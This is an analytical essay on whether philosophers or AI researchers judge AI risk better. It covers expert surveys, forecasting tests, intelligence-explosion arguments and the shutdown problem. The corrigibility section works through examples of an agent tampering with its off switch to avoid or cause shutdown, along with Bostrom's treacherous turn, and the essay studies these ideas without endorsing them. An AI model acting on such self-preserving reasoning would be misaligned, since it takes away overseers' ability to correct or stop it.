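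In 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. The average chance of an existential catastrophe given at the Thessaloniki conference twelve years earlier was also 18%. Because the questions differed, the match is weak evidence that computer scientists have come to share the theorists' view, and agreement between the two groups would not show that the figure is right.

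About one in ten of the people invited replied. If everyone who did not reply would have put the risk below 10%, the true share of researchers who put it at 10% or more would be about 5% instead of 51%. That assumption is extreme, but the replies alone cannot rule it out. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her methods are. Her survey is far better evidence of what AI researchers think than a few quotations from famous ones. But even a higher response rate would not show whether the researchers are right.

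Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio rightly says this does not refute AI Impacts' figures. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about something happening now. Even among AI Impacts' respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% who were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

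Computer scientists also differ among themselves. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The AI Impacts survey's organisers think it probably includes too few company researchers, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues it sampled. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have a financial stake in the technology.

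The Forecasting Research Institute is running something closer to a real test. It asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical forecasts and later measures how accurate they were, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

According to Portfolio, the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The company heads know more about unreleased systems but also gain more from high expectations, so the difference does not show who is right.

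The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the public's median estimate was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts' was 18%. If experts tend to underestimate progress, as the shifting dates in AI Impacts' surveys suggest, most people underestimate it more. That would be some evidence that technical knowledge improves forecasts about AI, but only scoring the forecasts can confirm it. Comparing experts with the public also doesn't show how well philosophers forecast.

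### Whether philosophers judge better

Philosophers might claim to be less easily swayed by how a question is presented. The 56-year gap in AI Impacts' results shows that AI researchers are susceptible to this. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the claim by giving professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities several moral puzzles in varying order.

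In one familiar pair of cases, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can save them by switching the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to save them is to push one person into the car's path. Whether it is right to switch the car should not depend on which case people read first, but the order affected their judgements, and by about as much among philosophers as in the other two groups. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

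In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers' judgements were biased because they answered too quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different ways of describing the case. They also tested a puzzle about a disease, in which the same outcome can be described as lives saved or as deaths. Neither the delay nor familiarity with the problem reduced the bias, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the specific issue did no better.

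These results bear on how well placed philosophers are, because many philosophers test principles against their intuitions about particular cases. If those intuitions depend on the order of the cases, the principles may too. Disagreement among philosophers gives some protection, since a colleague who met the cases in another order may notice the problem. But the experiments concern moral judgements about very short stories, so they do not show that philosophers are bad at spotting flaws in arguments about superintelligence, which takes a different skill.

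In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez compared American students who had majored in different subjects, using tests of verbal and logical reasoning and a questionnaire about intellectual habits. Philosophy students did better than those in other subjects, even after Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for differences between the students when they started college.

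The adjustment is important because philosophy may attract students who already reason well. It cannot remove the problem completely, since students chose their own subjects, and those who chose philosophy might have improved faster anyway. The questionnaire also relied on what students said about themselves. Still, if studying philosophy does improve reasoning, philosophers have an advantage in work such as checking whether Chalmers's conclusion follows from his premises.

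Skill in reasoning is not by itself an advantage in forecasting, because the premises may be false. Someone can reason perfectly from the premise that language is easy for computers to the conclusion that a summer is enough to make progress on it. None of the students' tests measured whether they could tell which premises about technology would turn out to be true.

### What a fair test would need

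Nobody appears to have compared philosophers and computer scientists well enough to settle which group forecasts AI better. A researcher could do so by choosing people at random from the staff lists of philosophy and computer science departments and paying them enough that even those who find the subject silly would take part. Recruiting at a conference on AI risk would repeat the problem with Müller and Bostrom's survey. Including some historians or chemists would also help, because without a group trained in neither field, the researcher could not tell whether training in philosophy or computer science had improved the forecasts.

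Everyone should answer the same questions in a randomly varied order, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affects answers. Each question needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how precise the rule has to be. It asked when a government would restrict the release of an AI system, and the median expert gave 25% odds of this by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released, though many people would call it a restriction.

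Someone other than the forecasters must score the predictions. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about technology in 2009. Nine volunteers assessed them for Armstrong and colleagues, who allowed two extra years, and 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true". That is impressive for such specific predictions, but reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned had put his success at 102 out of 108 predictions, or 94%.

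The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event occurred, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 40% scores 0.36. A good score on one question is little evidence of good judgement, but an average over a hundred questions would begin to separate judgement from luck.

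Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for existential catastrophe, the risk that matters most. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 1%. If 2050 arrives safely, they had given that outcome probabilities of 90% and 99%, so the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 24 independent questions of this kind, all turning out well, to favour the second person by ten to one, and there is only one. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. A researcher would therefore have to test forecasters on smaller, earlier events, such as whether an AI agent will escape its developer's control by a certain date, and then argue that people who predict these well are also better judges of the catastrophe.

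## What philosophical work has contributed to technical work

Neither group's forecasts give it a clear right to lead, but a philosopher who cannot predict when superintelligence will arrive may still draw a distinction that an engineer needs. Philosophers and technical researchers have both worked on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, how to build an agent that lets people switch it off, and how to write down values for a model to learn. For each problem, it matters what the philosophers added and whether someone else could have added it.

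### What Chalmers's premises require

Chalmers's argument has three premises, which he called equivalence (people will build human-level AI), extension (AI+ will soon follow) and amplification (AI++ will soon follow AI+).

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise seems more plausible than it did in 2010.

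The amplification premise is harder to defend. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that design ability rises in step with intelligence, which Aleksander disputed. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence more than doubles in eight generations and keeps growing. But Chalmers admits that the thesis might fail. If each gain were only half the one before, as in McDermott's example, a first gain of 10% would lead to a total gain of no more than about 21%.

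Chalmers also noticed that the argument doesn't need general intelligence, only some capacity, which he called G, that helps a system build other systems with more of it. Programming ability might be one. People mostly care about other capacities, such as doing science or taking over the world, and an explosion in G will extend to those only if they are correlated with G. He added that the process could in principle start below the human level, with a system that was good at improving itself but little else.

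### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The most detailed philosophical attack on the amplification premise is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of population growth, which implied an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth was accelerating at the time, but the acceleration did not last.

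He gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

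In his 2022 working paper of the same title, Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it will never run more than ten times faster. This is correct, but a tenfold limit on AI research would still allow a decade of progress in a year.

He also objects that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. This objection depends on the scale, because a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores, and another 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten. Chalmers had already warned that changing the scale used to measure intelligence could make his own argument fail.

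Thorstad is most convincing about Chalmers's evidence. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about whether returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. It also concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

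Thorstad took the evidence about falling research productivity and the argument about bottlenecks from economists. His own contribution was to show which premise these points count against and how little Chalmers had said to defend it.

### Measuring the feedback loop

Dietterich asked Bostrom what experiments could test the idea of an intelligence explosion, and economists now have a partial answer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power for training. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

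In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They measure the strength of each step by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

return to research × effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

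If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself, whereas below 1 each gain leads to a smaller one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. When algorithmic efficiency triples, a given level of ability needs a third as much computing power to train. They measure capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

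Nobody has measured the last elasticity properly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

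Even a loop this weak would more than double the effect of each improvement, without causing runaway growth. With 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Progress can be rapid when this number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

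The conclusion that the loop is too weak is fragile. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself.

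Other evidence suggests the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, which also needs computing power for experiments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews an earlier Anthropic risk report, likewise cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point.

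So the loop is probably below the threshold, but no one should rely on the margin. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

These estimates bear on the proportionality thesis, and therefore on the amplification premise. They also remove the problem with scales, because stretching the index would change both the effect of algorithms on capability and the effect of capability on research, and the two changes would cancel out. But the estimates have the weakness that Thorstad found in the Turing example, since they describe one point on a curve, while Chalmers's premise concerns systems more intelligent than any person.

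Anthropic's other measurements are more relevant to the equivalence premise because they show how much AI design work a machine can already do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

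The 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If Claude does a quarter of the tasks but the rest take people as long as before, research may hardly speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that the company's most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, which is a different skill from carrying out a task. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power may become one too. Both companies describe the kind of obstacle Thorstad had in mind.

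But Thorstad overstates his case when he says that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but that is a big assumption, and the model does not predict whether it will hold. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will increase as companies add more agents and computing power, so progress will look closer to linear.

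Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first, because AI does best where answers are easy to check. This is very close to Chalmers's distinction between G and the capacities that people care about. *Recursive Criticality* claims that feedback can become self-amplifying at any level of capability, which resembles his remark about starting below the human level. Chalmers identified the right distinctions years before anyone could measure them, though he could not say how strong the feedback loop was.

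### An agent with a shutdown button

The second problem is how to build a capable agent that has no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Brian Leiter's question about pulling the plug assumes that the agent will let people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford, explains why this is difficult to ensure.

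Suppose a delivery robot can deliver four parcels in the morning and six in the afternoon. There is a 50% chance that its operator will shut it down at noon by pressing a button. The robot can give up one morning delivery to tamper with the button, which cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%. If its only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, it can expect to deliver 7 by leaving the button alone (half of 4 plus half of 10) and 8.4 by tampering (a tenth of 3 plus nine tenths of 9). So it tampers, even though nobody programmed it to avoid being shut down.

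The obvious remedy is to reward the robot for shutting down, but the right reward depends on how much work there is that afternoon. On a normal afternoon, a bonus worth six parcels makes both outcomes equally good, so the robot would lose a parcel by tampering and gain nothing. The table shows what happens when the amount of afternoon work changes, if the robot can also give up a delivery to raise the chance of shutdown to 90%.

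| Bonus for shutdown | Afternoon parcels | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of the best way to interfere | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 8.4 | Prevents shutdown |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 9 | Leaves the button alone |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | 14.4 | Prevents shutdown |
| 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | Causes shutdown |

The designer could recalculate the bonus every time, so that the robot is always indifferent. Soares and colleagues studied a proposal of this kind and found that the robot would have no reason to keep the button working. It might also build another machine that ignored the button.

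The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One important condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

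If someone is exactly indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one will make her prefer it. Often, though, people still have no preference after a small improvement. Someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music would probably still be undecided if the law firm offered another £10 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £10 would have made her choose law.

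Thornley proposes giving an agent this kind of gap in its preferences. The robot would prefer ten parcels in a full day to nine, and four in a half day to three, but would have no preference between any half day and any full day. It must also judge risky choices by comparing days of the same length. Leaving the button alone brings four parcels if the day is short and ten if it is long, while tampering brings three and nine. Tampering is worse in both cases, so the robot leaves the button alone. It would do the same whether the afternoon brought one parcel or a hundred, and whether tampering made shutdown more likely or less.

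A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that a clever trader could exploit them. The robot might swap a full day with ten parcels for a half day with four, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the half day for a full day with nine, ending up worse off than it began. But it can avoid this by following a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up, which would make it refuse the second swap.

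Thornley and four co-authors tested part of the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. An agent trained only to collect coins has a reason to choose whichever run length gives it more coins. The researchers instead rewarded agents for the share of available coins they collected in a run of the length they chose, and reduced the reward for lengths an agent had chosen too often.

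Suppose the reward for a length is multiplied by 0.9 for each time an agent has chosen it beyond its fair share. An agent that has chosen the long run four times out of four is two above that share, so another long run earns 0.81 times the normal reward, while a short run earns 1.23 times. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. The researchers measured how random its choices were by their entropy, which for two lengths is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times in ten.

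The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose randomly between lengths. This shows that the reward can produce the intended pattern in a very simple setting, but not that a far more capable agent would refuse to give anything up to influence its shutdown in situations unlike its training. An agent that understood the test could also act neutral until it mattered, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. And an agent that accepts shutdown can still do a lot of harm before anyone shuts it down.

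In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the computer scientists Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a different solution, which was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, but letting a well-informed person veto the plan is worth 6, so the machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine becomes confident and the person is fallible. If the machine assigns a 99% chance to the plan being worth 10, and the person judges wrongly one time in twenty, acting at once is worth 9.8 and letting the person decide is worth about 9.4.

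Thornley's contribution to the shutdown problem was to ask which assumption about rational agents caused the trouble, prove that it was hard to avoid, and turn the alternative into something that people could train. An economist could have proposed the same thing. Philosophers did not discover the shutdown problem or invent incomplete preferences, and theirs is not the only solution. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and later a Nobel laureate in economics, published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962.

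### The reasons in Claude's constitution

The third problem is the one companies cannot postpone, because any model they release already has some values built into it. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The latest version appeared on 21 January 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, it runs to 78 pages, and the philosopher Amanda Askell led the work on it.

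Earlier constitutions for Claude were mainly lists of principles, some taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the original method, a model drafted an answer, criticised the draft against a principle, and rewrote it. Engineers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and those judgements guided further training.

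The 2026 version of the constitution gives reasons as well as instructions. For example, it says Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying they love a disappointing present. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to an enormous number of people, so a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust on a much larger scale.

When Anthropic published the constitution, it explained that Claude itself uses the text to produce training material. Claude writes conversations in which the document might be relevant, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers. This turns a moral argument into thousands of examples from which a model can learn. For the passage on honesty, Claude might invent a user who has written a bad poem and wants praise, then rank a tactful but truthful answer above a flattering one.

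The constitution also deals with shutdown, but it gives Claude a reason not to resist, whereas Thornley wants to remove the motive for resisting. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, and argues that this is wise even if Claude's values are good, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. Suppose the chance of this is 5%, and that a disaster caused by bad values would be 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary correction. If an unnecessary correction counts as 1 unit of harm, accepting correction has an expected harm of 0.95, against 50 for resisting it. However, a model with bad values may learn to repeat this reason without being moved by it.

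Descriptions of the document are easier to find than evidence that it works. Hindustan Times credits models trained on strict moral rules with greater honesty, "a trait widely noted in Claude". This reputation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be, because Claude differs from other models in many ways besides its constitution. Describing the constitution as mainly a set of strict rules is also misleading, because it has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but otherwise relies mostly on judgement.

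In an earlier and more informative experiment at Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity" (*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, 2023). The largest models generalised well from it, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power. Longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

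This shows that written principles can change a model's behaviour, at least in conversation. But one sentence that needed no philosopher achieved much of the effect, which weakens the case that the philosophical detail is essential. A better test would train one copy of a model on the constitution's instructions alone and another on the instructions with their reasons, then test both copies on cases that neither text mentions. If the second copy did better, the arguments themselves would have contributed to the improvement.

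Lawyers or novelists could probably have written a constitution too. Philosophers have an advantage in writing passages that must distinguish cases that look alike, such as lying to someone and declining to tell her something, but less of one in deciding what the values should be. Roman Yampolskiy objects that morality is "historically unstable" and "culturally variable", so a company that writes it down risks fixing the views of one time and place. Anthropic can revise the document, but the company still decides what counts as an improvement.

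### Work that engineers ignored

A sceptic can object that these three cases were chosen because they succeeded. To find out how often philosophy helps, someone would have to list everything philosophers have proposed about AI and count how much of it engineers used. The list would include many failures. Six years after Wei Dai published his list of problems, he knew of no concrete follow-up to it. Smart and colleagues found that most papers on aligning AI with human values never said what values are, though philosophers have written about this for centuries.

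Even the intelligence explosion is a doubtful example of philosophy contributing to technical work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, but not Chalmers or Thorstad, so the resemblance between their narrow and broad capabilities and Chalmers's distinction is not evidence that he influenced them. They may well have drawn the distinction without him, in which case his paper was right but made no difference to theirs. They also cite a 2026 paper on measuring the automation of AI research that the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves co-wrote, so philosophers have had some part in the measurements.

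Critics can fairly say that philosophical work on the shutdown problem came late. Thornley's theorems appeared nine years after Soares and colleagues set out the problem, and more than sixty years after Aumann's paper. Bostrom himself values a discovery by how much earlier people get to use it. By that test, an answer that arrives after companies have settled on their methods may be worth little.

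Philosophical work can be useful even when engineers ignore it. AI researchers largely dismissed Dreyfus in 1965, but they would have made better predictions if they had listened to him. Still, engineers have good reason to ignore most of what outsiders tell them, because much of it is wrong and checking it takes time.

The three cases differ in how closely the philosophers worked with people who build AI systems. Chalmers published in a journal of consciousness studies, and his distinctions had no visible effect on the later measurements. Thornley helped run experiments showing that agents could learn the behaviour he wanted. Askell works at the company that trains the model, and her arguments go directly into its training. The cases suggest that a good argument often needs someone to bring it into technical work, though three cases cannot prove that closeness explains the difference.

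## What publication and promotion reward

Chalmers was already well known when he published his argument for an intelligence explosion, and Askell works for a company that needed a constitution for its models. Few academics are in either position. Most have to publish to get a job and keep it, so they have a reason to choose questions they can answer before their contracts run out. This discouraged work on superintelligence in both philosophy and computer science, though in somewhat different ways.

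### Winters and benchmarks

Computer scientists report most progress on AI at conferences, typically as a measurable improvement on an established problem. Measurement helps reviewers agree, because even reviewers with different ideas of intelligence can see that one program schedules a telescope's observations better than another.

According to Conitzer, researchers learned from the "AI winters", the funding cuts that followed the field's early promises, to avoid anything others might see as hype or as outside science.

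But he also gives better reasons for the move to narrower problems. Many of these problems were difficult obstacles to more capable AI, and their solutions were often useful. Research on automated planning, for example, helped astronomers schedule the Hubble Space Telescope. A researcher who gave up on "intelligence" and took up scheduling may have been protecting her reputation or doing better science, and her publication list would look the same either way.

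Students pick up the same priorities. Conitzer says a typical introductory AI course, including his own, spends a little time on puzzles such as Searle's Chinese room and then moves quickly to technical material, such as writing a program that plays Connect Four.

AI research also moves fast. In biology, a publishable result can take a whole six-year doctorate, whereas AI experiments are quick and competition is fierce, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Many researchers therefore post their papers online first, and colleagues have often read the important ones before the conference begins. Someone who spends six years on one question has nothing to present at these conferences in the meantime.

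### Four articles

Philosophers rely more on journals, and the most prestigious journals reject nearly everything. The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP, 2024) reported an average acceptance rate of 21.1% at 50 journals in 2023, but *Ethics* accepted only 1.5% of submissions and the *Philosophical Review* 2.2%.

Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025 and accepted one. The site later added that this makes the acceptance rate look lower than it is, because the count leaves out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025. Many of the 403 were also still under review or revision. The philosopher Brian Weatherson estimated in the comments that about nine would be accepted, which is still only about 2%.

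Smaller journals can be hard to publish in too. The European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *Acceptance rates and review time* shows that submissions rose from 42 in 2021 to 88 in 2025, while the acceptance rate fell from 61% to 16.3%.

Authors who reported their experiences to the American Philosophical Association (2024) between 2019 and 2023 waited an average of 3.2 months for a first verdict, and about 15% waited more than six months. Such reports can be unreliable. The *Journal of Philosophy* page on the same site, APA Journal Surveys, gives an acceptance rate of about 22%, roughly ten times what Weatherson's estimate implies, perhaps because authors are more likely to report acceptances than rejections. But the waiting times are believable, since the journals' own figures in PJIP's survey show about 95 days for external review.

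A philosophy journal takes about as long to reach one verdict as a fast AI conference. Publishing in philosophy is slower overall because a paper may be rejected several times, and its author can normally submit it to only one journal at a time. One commenter on Daily Nous said that trying to get into a "big" journal had tied up papers for more than a year at key times in his job search.

Peer review also favours papers that respond to existing work. Philosophers accepted only 44% of the review invitations that PJIP counted, and reviewers are harder to find for a paper on a new question. When a paper replies to a well-known article, the editor can ask people who are already debating that article and will know what to check.

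Timothy Scriven, another commenter on Daily Nous, found it hard to imagine that a journal would now accept W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", one of the most influential philosophy papers of the twentieth century. He thought it sloppy in places but imaginative, and feared that peer review was filtering out such work. Kenny Easwaran replied that as a reviewer he would have told Quine to shorten the first four sections, because the interesting part comes after them. But he admitted that people find it easier to engage with arguments and to ask for more precision. Good's speculative 1965 article would probably be even harder to publish now.

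Philosophers do not need many articles to get a permanent post. LaCroix (2026), in *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market*, analysed a 2025 survey of current students and people who had graduated since 2014.

| Group | Median articles | Mean articles |
|---|---|---|
| All graduates, at graduation | 1 | 2.0 |
| Those now in permanent academic posts, at graduation | 2 | 2.6 |
| Those now in temporary academic posts, at graduation | 1 | 1.5 |
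| Those now outside universities, at graduation | 0 | 0.8 |
| Those with a permanent post, when they got their first one | 4 | 5.5 |

The number of articles philosophers have published by graduation has not risen over the decade, although many believe that expectations keep going up. The survey cannshow that the extra articles got people their jobs. The doctoral programmes that place graduates best often have modest publication averages, which LaCroix thinks may reflect their reputation and connections. A book might suit a long question better than articles, but most people had not published one when they got their first permanent post.

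The timing of publications seems to matter more than their number. Weatherson, commenting on LaCroix's results, said he had happily hired people who had no publications and were still finishing their doctorates, but would consider it "a pretty big red flag" if someone had published nothing after two or three years in temporary research posts. Another professor said his department looks for one or two publications to make sure a candidate can publish, then judges the quality of the ideas.

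### Six years on a three-year contract

Suppose a philosopher has a three-year contract and one published article, and will apply for permanent posts after 30 months. She can write a series of short papers that take six months each, or start on a question that will take six years.

If she writes short papers, she finishes the first four after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. Suppose each verdict takes 3.2 months, journals accept one submission in five, and she immediately sends any rejected paper to another journal. By month 30, there is time for seven verdicts on the first paper, five on the second, three on the third and one on the fourth. The chance that a journal has accepted the first paper by then is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. The chances for the others are 67%, 49% and 20%.

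She can therefore expect about 2.2 acceptances, for a total of just over three articles, and has only a 3% chance of getting no new ones. If she tries only journals that accept one submission in fifty, she can expect about 0.3 acceptances and has a 72% chance of getting none. These figures are slightly generous, because they allow no time for revisions and assume that a paper rejected by one journal is no less likely to be accepted by the next.

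If she chooses the long question, she applies with the one article she started with, and hiring committees may see Weatherson's red flag.

She will probably lose her job before she can answer the question, even if it seems important enough to justify the risk. Suppose the six-year project has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 40 short papers, so its expected value is 20 short papers. Suppose also that she has a 30% chance of a permanent post if she writes short papers and a 5% chance if she doesn't, and that without one she leaves research after three years.

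| Her position | Expected value of short papers | Expected value of the six-year question |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract | 6 + (30% × 6) = 7.8 | 5% × 20 = 1 |
| Permanent post | 12 | 20 |

The researcher should choose the long question if she has a permanent post. On the contract, she should write short papers even if she cares only about the research, unless the long question's answer would be worth more than 300 of them.

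It would help if hiring committees were more understanding, but not enough. If they ignored her publications and gave her a 30% chance of being hired whichever question she chose, the long question would be worth 6, still less than 7.8. On these assumptions, the short contract is itself an obstacle.

A researcher can write short papers first and start a long project after getting tenure, but this uses up years in which she might have done her best work, and any doctoral students who join the project will soon be looking for jobs themselves. She could also publish the long project in parts, if the parts make sense separately. Thornley was able to do this with his work on shutdown, publishing theorems about the problem and then experiments on a possible solution.

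### A poor career choice

Superintelligence used to be a bad topic for an ambitious philosopher, according to a comment under Roko's forum post *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010). The commenter said that philosophers accepted Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning, which is about what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers, but that his work on superintelligence was "not career-optimal by a large margin on a standard philosophy track". Even in machine ethics, then a small field, the commenter said that writing about military drones helped a career much more than writing about existential risk.

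Another comment in the thread cited the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about machine intelligence but spent many years getting tenure, mostly by working on fairly standard topics. One participant thought these comments exaggerated how much universities restrict people, since the main purpose of tenure is to let them study more or less what they like.

None of them offered data. The thread was partly an argument about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations, so its supporters had a reason to emphasise the faults of universities. Still, the claim fits Bostrom's 1998 paper, which first appeared outside philosophy. Donors later paid for institutes where researchers had more freedom.

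The topic has since become a better choice. Chalmers's published argument gave other philosophers something to answer, and Thorstad could write a detailed paper based on objections to it. Some departments now advertise posts in the philosophy of AI.

### Credit for finding fault

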